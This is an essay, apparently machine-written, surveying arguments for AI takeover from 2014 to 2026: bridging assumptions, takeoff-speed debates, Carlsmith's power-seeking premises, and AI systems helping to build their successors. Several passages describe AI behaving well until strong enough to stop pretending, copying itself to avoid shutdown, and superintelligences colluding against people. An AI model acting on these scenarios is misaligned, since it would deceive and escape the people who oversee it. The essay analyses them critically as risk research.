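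The sample may be biased too. The first two groups came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted. Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. To learn what other non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them by email, but only three replied, too few to show whether the sample was biased.

The second question is more useful here because it measures part of the gap between a capable worker and something much more powerful. The experts thought machines were unlikely to close that gap within two years. Multiplying the overall medians (50 percent times 10 percent) gives a rough 5 percent chance both that HLMI would exist by 2040 and that machines far beyond people would follow within two years. A writer who gives the date for HLMI and then describes a fast takeoff is therefore combining a forecast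 that most of these experts accepted with an event that most of them thought improbable.

Even the second question is only about whether machines would be more skilled than people. A thousand separate programs belonging to rival companies could greatly surpass every human in most professions without any of them being in a position to take over. The survey had no questions about whether machines would redesign themselves, whether one would get far ahead, or whether it would have aims of its own. In 1972, however, the AI researcher Donald Michie had asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, as well as when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About half of those who answered the question about takeover called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

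Müller and Bostrom conflated two thresholds, HLMI and superintelligence, when they reported the answers to their last question. They put it under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but it asks about the long-run effects of HLMI. On average, respondents gave a 13 percent chance that the effects would be bad on balance and an 18 percent chance of an existential catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom's conclusion adds these together and presents the 31 percent total as the risk from developing superintelligence. A respondent who chose "bad" might have been thinking of mass unemployment. The confusion is probably modest, since the question concerned the long run and came straight after the one about machines that far surpass people, but the answers don't show how much of the 31 percent depends on superintelligence. The 100 most-cited authors gave existential catastrophe only an 8 percent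 chance.

### The bridging assumptions

Getting from "machines can do most jobs" to "one machine can take control" requires at least six assumptions:

1. The system can redesign itself, or design a better successor.
2. The returns are high, so that each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep growth going.
3. The human-level stage is short, so that people have little time to react.
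4. One system leads, with a gap that imitators and rivals don't close.
5. That system has stable goals, which it pursues and protects.
6. Its lead becomes power over the world outside the computer.

Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom had argued for each of these claims by 2014, and Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey records people who denied most of them. The first claim is perhaps the easiest to accept if a machine can do every job, since AI research is a job. But "most professions" could exclude AI research, and a typical human can't do it.

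The computer scientist Drew McDermott questioned the second assumption, pointing out that there were no good examples of algorithms that anyone could improve indefinitely. The physicist David Deutsch denied that the human-level stage would lead to anything higher. He argued that human minds can already reason about everything and that computers could at best speed up the experiments needed to test ideas. But even if Deutsch was right about the quality of thought, many machines that reason as well as people, but much faster, could leave people little time to react.

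Francis Heylighen, who studies collective intelligence, rejected the fourth assumption. He argued that a society's combined intelligence always exceeds an individual's. His objection is close to Hanson's, and it is the hardest of these to answer by reasoning alone, because it depends on how much one project can do without everybody else.

Blay Whitby, a philosopher of AI, doubted the last two assumptions. He argued that AGIs would have no particular motive to act against people, and noted that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority in the past. The historical point is a fair warning against treating intelligence as power, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the most and least intelligent people are much closer to each other in intelligence than a superintelligence would be to either.

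### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented to show how the assumptions combine. Each probability is conditional on everything in the rows above it having already happened.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do most jobs by a certain date | 50% | 50% |
| At least one can redesign itself or design a better successor | 90% | 45% |
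| The returns are high enough to sustain growth | 60% | 27% |
| The human-level stage is too short for people to react | 70% | 18.9% |
| One system gets far ahead | 50% | 9.5% |
| It has stable goals of its own | 60% | 5.7% |
| Its lead becomes control of the world | 70% | 4.0% |

The date applies only to the first row, and the later steps could happen after it. The result is a 4 percent chance that a machine takes control by this route, although none of the steps is improbable. The chance would be about 27 percent if each of the six bridging steps had a probability of 90 percent, and 0.8 percent if each had a probability of 50 percent. Two people who agree about when machines will do most jobs can therefore differ more than thirtyfold in the probability they give to takeover.

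Yudkowsky's report points out that whether an AI's rise to great power is good or bad depends on its goals, so even the outcome in the last row may not be a disaster. He expected the wrong goals because of what he called the *complexity of value thesis*, which holds that human values contain so much information that no simple instruction, such as "make people happy", would lead to a future worth having. If someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the AI's goals are disastrously wrong, the 4 percent in that row falls to a 3.2 percent chance of disaster.

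### Two limits of such products

The steps are correlated. Yudkowsky argued that if the returns to self-improvement are large enough, one machine will win almost regardless of everything else. High returns therefore also make a short human-level stage and a single leader more likely. Multiplying conditional probabilities accounts for this, but people can easily estimate the probability of each step on its own and multiply those numbers instead.

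The resulting error can be large. Suppose there is an even chance that returns are enormous. If they are, each of three later steps has a 90 percent chance. If they aren't, each has a 10 percent chance. Someone who considers the three steps one at a time will give each of them 50 percent, and multiplying these gives 12.5 percent. The correct answer is the average of the two cases:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

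This is 36.5 percent, almost three times as high. The same mistake lets a sceptic make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and giving each a modest probability.

Catastrophe could also happen in other ways. In the illustrative table, machines that can do most jobs exist in 50 percent of cases. In about 46 percent of cases, such machines exist but none takes control through the chain of steps. If people lost control in a tenth of those remaining cases, through the gradual reliance that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, that would add about 4.6 percentage points to the risk, more than the whole chain contributes. They also mention that a group of people might use AGIs to seize power. Many AGIs might also compete, and the ones that care least about human values might win because caring about them slows the others down. An intelligence explosion could also begin before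 machines can do most jobs, in which case the 50 percent in the first row is not an upper limit on the risk.

Sotala and Yampolskiy used a much lower threshold to argue that the subject deserved study. They compared it with asteroids, which people study even though the chance of an impact that threatens civilization in the next century is probably below 0.1 percent. If there is an even chance of AGI in that time, a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe given AGI would be enough to match that risk. The probability from the chain in the table is well above that threshold, but it doesn't support treating takeover as the normal result of machines that can do most jobs.

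### Were the authors equivocating?

The main writers were not equivocating, because they argued openly for the steps between the forecast and the warning. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky presents the intelligence explosion, orthogonality, complexity of value and instrumental convergence as four separate theses, and says the case for each is much more complicated than his summary. He lists as open questions how steeply ability would be rising near the human level and whether one AI or many would take off.

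Yudkowsky did not rely on surveys for the date, either. He wrote, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" His median estimate differed by 45 years from that of Carl Shulman, a close collaborator, and they were still trying to work out why. The Singularity Institute's 2010 paper was also cautious about when human-level AI would arrive, and covered timing and the speed of an intelligence explosion in separate sections.

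These writers also presented opposing arguments. In 2013 MIRI published the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky as a book, which included Hanson's full case against a local takeoff. Sotala and Yampolskiy kept the chance of AGI separate from the chance of a hard takeoff after it, and Yampolskiy (2015) analysed the limits on self-improvement. Müller and Bostrom asked their second question because they did not assume that an answer to the first would also answer it.

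So the charge of equivocation is mostly wrong about the full texts. It fits better when someone combines the date from one text with the danger from another, or reads an abstract without the argument that follows it. The writers are partly responsible for this, since they could have used separate names for separate machines, as Bostrom did in his book. Old forecasts can also look new when they are reposted. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) is the same survey, posted online again more than twelve years after the experts answered it.

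Definitions can also become weaker when they are retold. *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia-style page on the blog A Medley of Potpourri, gives a version of Nilsson's test in which a machine has to do "an economically important job" as well as people do, though Nilsson had asked for the whole list of jobs, from programmer to dishwasher. The page also reports that GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, with judges taking it for the human 73 percent of the time. That test used five-minute text conversations, while MIRI's 2013 version had required half an hour, with sound and pictures.

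## 2015 to 2022: risk arguments without a seed AI

The seed AI described in 1999 was a program that would understand its own source code. By 2015, the most successful AI systems had very little source code to understand. In deep learning, engineers write a fairly short program that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until a network of simple units gives good answers on a large set of examples. The network's skill is in the weights, which nobody writes and hardly anyone can interpret. An AI that could read all of its own weights would still need to work out which ones to change to become more intelligent.

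These systems improved quickly anyway, because companies trained bigger networks on more data with more computers. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at Go than any human after about a day of playing against itself. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could write passable text on almost any subject. Neither system had redesigned itself. Researchers could tell little about a network's abilities from its design, so they judged it mainly by the tasks it could do. Defining AGI by the work a system could do fitted that habit and suited companies that hoped to sell the work.

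### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because "systems" is plural, many different programs could meet this definition together.

The Charter's definition also differs from the expert surveys' definition of HLMI, which required a machine to match a typical human in most professions. Suppose that 30 office workers each produce $200,000 a year and 70 manual workers each produce $60,000. Machines that outperform only the office workers do 30 percent of the jobs but 59 percent of the work by value. If "most" refers to value, they would be AGI under the Charter even if no machine could do the manual work.

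Only the words "highly autonomous" suggest an agent, and OpenAI's leaders did not always include them. In 2019 two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote "automated systems" instead in *The OpenAI Mission*, a term that also covers machines that don't plan.

The Charter's promises, however, concern something more dangerous than workplace automation. OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and worried about a late race with no time for safety precautions. If a careful project with good values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A company would have little reason to give up its main business if AGI only automated office work. These promises make sense if AGI could give somebody overwhelming power or escape control, but the Charter's definition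 of AGI implies neither. Readers had to connect the definition to these dangers themselves, and many knew the argument from Bostrom.

Press coverage mixed the meanings further. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the economic definition, explained it as making machines "smarter than people", and added that opinions differed on whether AGI was the Holy Grail or Pandora's box. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* used a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 mentioned AGI twice, down from 12 times, and dropped the promise to stop competing, according to the blog post *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026).

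### Krakovna: danger without an explosion

By 2015, some researchers had stopped relying on self-improvement to explain the danger. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015), a machine learning researcher, complained that sceptics dismissed AI risk altogether because an intelligence explosion sounded like science fiction. She thought an explosion fairly likely, but expected general AI to threaten human existence even if one was impossible.

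In her account, people improve the AI. Companies and governments want the most powerful AI they can get and have no reason to stop at the human level, so her argument does not need a machine that redesigns itself with high returns. She kept a version of the short human-level stage, because slow institutions might fail to keep up even with a change that took months or years. She also kept the assumption about goals, citing Omohundro's drives, and the assumption about power, since an AI with internet access might copy itself onto thousands of computers and become very hard to shut down.

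Her most concrete example is an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search instead produced a makeshift radio that met the specification by picking up signals from nearby computers. This is good evidence that optimization exploits gaps in instructions, even without general intelligence. But the circuit did not resist being switched off. The argument that such failures could threaten human existence still depends on the drives, and therefore on building an agent whose goals extend beyond its task.

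### Christiano: a takeoff that takes years

Paul Christiano's account still included self-improvement, but it took place across the economy. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Even a slow takeoff would therefore bring by far the fastest growth in history. Christiano expected AI to transform the world before anyone had a superintelligence.

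His main reason was that if a project can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have made a large profit six months earlier by spending half as much on a weaker AI. He also responded to Yudkowsky's favorite evidence, the great difference in achievement between humans and chimpanzees. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for technological ability, so a small change in the brain could improve it greatly. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

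In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay. Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone. He thought regulation would keep AI's progress from showing up in economic statistics. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, people still wait months for trials and approval. This is a strong objection to measuring AI's ability by economic output, but it does not show that ability will jump.

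He also rejected Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement would come well before great self-improvement. He pointed out that a nuclear pile behaves very differently when each neutron leads to 1.001 new ones instead of 0.999, but the time between rounds also matters, as Fermi's pile showed. At 1.001, the gain per round takes 693 rounds to double, or about 58 years if each round is a month-long training run. Crossing the threshold produces a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are short or the multiplication factor soon rises far above 1.

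Christiano was less certain than the contrast suggests. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* by the blogger Scott Alexander. A gradual takeoff might also leave little time. In a later model by Tom Davidson, described in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years, and clearly superhuman AI follows within another year. Davidson's report, which Open Philanthropy published, defines AGI as AI that could readily do almost all cognitive tasks, so a model that uses the economic sense of AGI can still produce a takeoff of a few years.

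Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a society that hands more and more decisions to AI systems trained on whatever is easy to measure. For instance, a police department's system might reduce reported crime rather than actual crime. People gradually lose the ability to understand or correct what is happening. Some systems might also acquire a general tendency to seek influence, and many could fail together during a crisis. Christiano keeps the assumption about bad goals, but in his account AI systems gain power because people delegate it to them, and no single machine has to defeat its rivals.

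### Drexler: services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, removed the agent as well. Drexler started from how people produce AI. Developers propose designs, collect data, train systems, test them and put them to use. Software could take over each of these tasks. As more of them become automatic, AI development speeds up, including the development of better tools for AI development.

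This is recursive self-improvement, but it happens across a group of research services, none of which has to improve itself. One service might propose 1,000 network designs and another test them, while people decide which to release. Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services". He expected the services to eventually cover nearly every task, including creating new services, so the whole collection would be as general as any AGI. If a new profession appeared, the collection could develop a service for it, unlike the fixed office suite imagined in the first section.

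Agents could exist in this world, but they would be one kind of product, with no special role in driving progress. Drexler argued that self-modifying agents would become easier to build but less useful, because the services would already provide what people wanted from such agents. By the time anyone built one, superintelligent services would probably already exist, and some could presumably help defend the world against it. Drexler therefore kept the assumption that AI can improve AI, perhaps with high returns, but dropped the assumptions of a single leader and a system with its own stable goals. People could still misuse the services to gain power.

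A collection of bounded services is safer only if developers are content with it. In the earlier dispute over tool AI, people had raised the possibility that owners would turn tools into agents. In Yudkowsky's September 2021 chat with anonymous researchers, one participant proposed restricting AI to well-specified problems where people understand each step before approving it. Another compared this to Drexler's model. Yudkowsky answered that an AI whose work people can check that closely is too weak to stop others from building a dangerous one. He expected somebody to steal code and "do things the easy way" about 50 years before the careful approach could match it.

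Even on that reply, bounded services might be safe, and its force depends on how much ability they sacrifice. His guess was fifty years. If bounded services are nearly as good as agents, there is much less pressure to build agents instead. Language models complicate the choice, since one broadly trained model can provide thousands of separate services. Drexler was right that a general system need not be a single agent pursuing one long-term goal, but developers did not have to build a separate specialist for every task.

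### Carlsmith: six premises about power

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, returned to agents but left out the intelligence explosion. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Their models of the world are good enough to represent what they could gain from power over people. Such a system need not rewrite itself or be good at everything.

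The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each with Carlsmith's rough probability.

| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
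| Some unsafe ones seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5 percent, and in 2022 raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. In his argument, the power-seeking may come from many systems together, so no single machine has to lead. Of the bridging assumptions, he assumes only that some systems pursue goals of their own and that they can turn their abilities into power. A fast takeoff would make the later premises more likely, but the argument does not require one.

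The table also makes disagreements easier to locate. Nate Soares, who led MIRI, responded to the report by putting the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85 percent. Replacing Carlsmith's 65 percent with that figure would raise the total only to 6.7 percent. Leaving the first row at 65 percent and changing the third, fourth and fifth to 90 percent each would raise it to 36 percent. The total depends much less on when AGI arrives than on whether developers can make safe systems and correct the unsafe ones in time.

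*Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, a 2024 review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, also treats power-seeking as an argument of its own. It separately discusses the hypothesis that human-level AI would lead to rapid further progress. In Bostrom's book, both were stages in the same route to takeover.

### What Yudkowsky no longer needed

In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said he could now imagine a system reaching human level and somewhat beyond through computing power alone, without the self-improvement he had thought necessary when he debated Hanson. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how little design a system needed before it began to generalize. He also found it more plausible that AI would spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

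He still thought that an AI well beyond people in all respects would find many ways to improve its own code and would tend to go foom. He made a possible exception for an AI that was superhuman only at designing proteins and molecular machines and had no goal of improving itself. One of the researchers objected that the available improvements might be small if existing learning algorithms were close to the best possible, and nobody in the chat had evidence that could settle this.

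In another conversation that year, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what kind of mistake Yudkowsky had made. Yudkowsky said his argument about self-improvement was correct but applied to a later stage, because using 10,000 specialized chips had worked first. He said he had always claimed that self-improvement would take AGI much further once it had got far enough, and that it was not how AI would reach "human-level generality". His early papers only partly support this. In 2002 he expected general intelligence to come before useful self-improvement. But in 2001 he expected the takeoff to begin well before the AI equalled a human, so self-improvement would have carried it past the human level.

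In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger defended MIRI's earlier emphasis as a response to people who thought AI could never far exceed humans. They wrote that seed AI had been Yudkowsky's leading guess, but that the important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly become far more capable than people. A commenter objected that the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI, and Yudkowsky's 1999 plan supports the commenter. Soares and Bensinger are more convincing about the debate with Hanson, where Yudkowsky was mainly arguing about how far and how fast an AI could go. They also admitted that MIRI had been slow to recognize deep learning's potential. In January 2015, Soares gave deep learning a 10 to 40 percent chance of leading to AGI.

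Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, from June 2022, is his fullest argument for AI risk that doesn't rely on a seed AI. It describes five ways an AI could become dangerous enough that people would get only one chance to make it safe. In two, the AI builds something smarter or improves itself. In the other three, it can already manipulate people or design a lethal molecular machine, with or without permission to build it.

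He continued to expect sudden gains in generality. In the version on MIRI's website, he argues that complicated minds work because of a fairly simple core. Evolution selected humans for surviving and having children, but the abilities it produced also got them to the Moon. Training an AI on enough different problems might find a similar core, and the AI would then become capable in many new areas at about the same time.

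Yudkowsky argued that an AI's good behavior might not extend as far as its abilities. Human technology grew enormously, but people also invented contraception, which defeats the reproductive goal evolution had "trained" them on. Failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs in every area, but nothing similar corrects a wrong goal that produces good behavior in training. He concluded that several safety measures could fail at once after a sharp rise in ability.

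The evolution example shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. It is weaker evidence that the change must be sudden. It is a single case, and Christiano's objection about what evolution was selecting for still applies. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as a collection of shallow patterns that would not scale to AGI, and expected AGI to look more like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Later language models went much further than that description suggested.

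*AGI Ruin* does not depend on a single leading project either. Yudkowsky expected that within two years of the first project gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. He argued that leaving several superintelligences to restrain one another would not help, because they might make a deal that excluded people. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might have to check the designs of another that wants staples. If each can verify the other's promises by examining its code, they can agree to approve the designs and divide the universe. The argument requires AIs that can understand one another far better than engineers understand neural networks, so it fits superintelligences much better than the first human-level systems.

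Because the gap between projects would be short, he also returned to something like his 1999 plan. A careful project would have to use its own AI, again as a strategic actor, to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors. He said he did not advocate this, but used it to indicate roughly how much power the project would need.

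### A robust conclusion or a convenient repair?

The revised arguments keep different parts of the original route to takeover.

| Bridging assumption | Krakovna | Christiano | Drexler | Carlsmith | *AGI Ruin* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI redesigns itself or a successor | Not needed | Yes, with many projects involved | Yes, across many services | Not needed | One route among several |
| Returns are high | Not needed | Yes | Possibly | Not needed | Not needed for the first disaster |
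| The human-level stage is short | Short for institutions | Years | Not needed | Not needed | Probably |
| One system leads | Not needed | No | No | Not needed | Not needed |
| Systems have goals of their own | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI gains power over the world | Yes | By delegation | Through its users | Yes | Yes |

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out the change while it was happening. He identified a sudden jump in ability as crucial to Bostrom's case. Such a jump would let one AI gain a decisive strategic advantage, rule out learning by trial and error, and make possible a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. If progress is gradual, we should expect weaker AIs to try to deceive people first, and some of them to get caught.

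According to a reader's summary published with Adamczewski's post, the gap between the best AI and the next best matters for a decisive strategic advantage, while the gap between AIs and people matters for Christiano's gradual loss of control. The second gap can grow even if every AI has close rivals. The reader also asked why people would not fix bad goals while AIs were still weak, and gave the plausible answer that the fault might be obvious but hard to fix, and that the AI might be useful enough for people to keep it running.

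Ben Garfinkel, also of the Future of Humanity Institute, examined the classic arguments in a 2020 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. He thought they relied on imagining something like a brain in a box, a single system that suddenly acquires broad abilities in a world where little else has changed. He also doubted that developers would produce great ability first and discover its goals afterward. A household robot that cleans well but throws out the owner's passport is not yet useful, so its makers have to improve its skill and its goals together. He argued, as Goertzel had in 2010, that the goals engineers choose need not be dangerous just because most possible goals are. Garfinkel still favored more work on AI safety, but thought the arguments for it needed much closer scrutiny than they had received.

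These criticisms raise the suspicion that people who were already worried about AI found new premises when the old ones looked weak. By then, careers and organizations depended on the conclusion. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that it was often unclear which of them actually motivated people in the field. Soares and Bensinger wrote that recent progress had "vindicated" the argument from self-improvement. But AI had advanced by another route, so their claim comes close to counting any impressive AI as support for the argument.

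There is also a good case that the conclusion is robust. Several premises of the newer arguments were in print before 2015. Omohundro described the drives in 2008, and Sotala and Yampolskiy described gradual dependence on AI in a survey that appeared in 2014. Christiano's and Carlsmith's estimates were much lower than Yudkowsky's, so they were not defending his. The conclusion also changed. Adamczewski says that Christiano and Katja Grace left open whether the harm they described would count as an existential catastrophe. Leaving out a premise can be a reasonable way to persuade people who reject it. *Set Sail For Fail?* does this openly, setting aside the assumptions that sound most like science fiction.

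Probabilities help separate the two explanations. Suppose someone thinks an intelligence explosion has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster and gradual loss of control has an independent 5 percent chance. The chance of at least one disaster is then 14.5 percent. If they learn that an explosion is impossible, they can still think AI is dangerous, but their estimate should fall to 5 percent. To keep it at 14.5 percent, they would need new evidence of some other danger.

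Deep learning did supply some new reasons for worry. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues had hoped that programmers could inspect an AI's design and see what it was trying to do, but nobody could do that with a large neural network. AI was also advancing faster than many people had expected, which left less time to solve the problem. Someone could therefore reasonably become less worried about self-rewriting code and more worried overall. This explains much of the shift, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty of disaster in *AGI Ruin*. That near-certainty still depends on good behavior failing to keep pace with ability.

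Ngo argued that if one surprise, deep learning, could make self-improvement less important than Yudkowsky had thought, another could do the same to his claims about how powerful AIs pursue goals. Yudkowsky agreed that another surprise might well come before AGI, but thought it a mistake to count on one that made AI safer. Soares and Bensinger asked critics to find out what MIRI predicted before declaring it wrong. On takeoff, at least, Yudkowsky had made a testable prediction. If world output doubled over four years and people were still in control at the end, that would be strong evidence against his view. Ordinary growth in the meantime would be much weaker evidence, because he expected it to continue right up to the disaster.

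## 2023 to 2026: AI systems that help to build their successors

The seed AI of 1999 was supposed to understand and rewrite its own source code. By 2025 a program could do a version of this, though it rewrote the code around its language model rather than the model itself. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, an ordinary program that lets the model read files, run commands and change code. Because the scaffold is source code, unlike the model's weights, an agent that can edit other people's software can also edit its own scaffold.

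### An agent that edits itself

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues built such an agent, using tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. It started with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those that scored well and had few descendants. That agent studied records of its own attempts at test problems, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version went into the archive if it could still edit code.

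The test problems came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. Each new version tried 10 problems, then 50 more if it could do basic editing, and the most promising versions tried 200. The starting agent solved 20 percent of the problems, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50 percent. By then it could view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one.

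The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, as did the rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive. In a control experiment, the starting agent wrote all the modifications, and the gains soon tapered off. So part of the improvement came from agents that had become better at improving agents, a small example of what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement in 2002. The new features also helped with models that were not used in the search. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 percent of the problems and the evolved agent 59.5 percent.

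The experiment provides little evidence about whether such a process could lead to runaway improvement. Scores are capped at 100 percent, one run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would keep improving. A better scaffold also cannot supply understanding that the model lacks. The researchers suggested letting a future system retrain its own model, which would remove that limit but require far more computing power.

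Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that reached 78.3 percent on a set of 60 problems, but that system used a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-editing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. This addresses a weak point in the original design, which relied on the assumption that an agent better at fixing bugs will also be better at improving itself.

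### Laboratories that use AI to build AI

A much larger process of self-improvement takes place at the companies that train the models. Sarma and colleagues report that in February 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully designing and developing its own successor without human help. The company had not reached that point.

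In September 2026 Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code contributions at Anthropic, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) explains that Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction, under human supervision; no part of the work was fully autonomous.

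The size of the speedup depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure |
|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| The same measure, third quarter of 2026 | More than 45 times |
| Output with AI compared with output without it, median estimate of 130 research staff, March 2026 | About 4 times |
| Speed of AI research with AI compared with the speed without it, August 2026 | Less than twice |

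The last figure comes from the company's August risk report, as cited in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It is consistent with the others because research involves much more than writing code. If coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes it 45 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.96 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

That other half includes deciding what to try and judging the results. AI does best at research when somebody has already given it a clear measure of success. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a small AI training program without changing what the program computes. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times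 as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the question and the scoring. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

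Results were much worse on research without such guidance. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported an experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

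This pattern fits what Yudkowsky expected of a young seed AI in 2002, but a few failures at open-ended research don't show that the next models will fail too. There are already some signs that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what to do next. The best model of November 2025 suggested something better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. These figures show progress between models, but not that models have better judgement than people, because the researchers had gone wrong in every case.

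Anthropic also argues that progress in AI seldom needs great new ideas and mostly comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. If that is right, AI could speed up its own development a great deal before it can choose good research questions. If progress instead depends on rare ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind all current leading models, human judgement would continue to limit the pace.

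### How large are the returns?

The 2013 dispute about *k*, the returns on cognitive reinvestment, now has a more measurable version. Economists use a quantity *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI does all the research, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers each time its software doubles in efficiency. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

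In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table applies those values to a simple model in which the number of chips stays constant and the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Time for each doubling compared with the one before | Time for the tenth doubling |
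|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 11,600 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | About 4 months |
| 3.6 | 39 percent shorter | About 4 days |

The possible outcomes include both a speedup that fades and an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60 percent chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

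The simple model leaves out experiments. AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on, so a laboratory with a million of them but no additional chips might have them all waiting for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labor can replace computing power, using data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. One of their models implied that it can do so fairly easily. The other, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, implied that more labor is of little use without more computing power. The data were not sufficient to determine which model was right.

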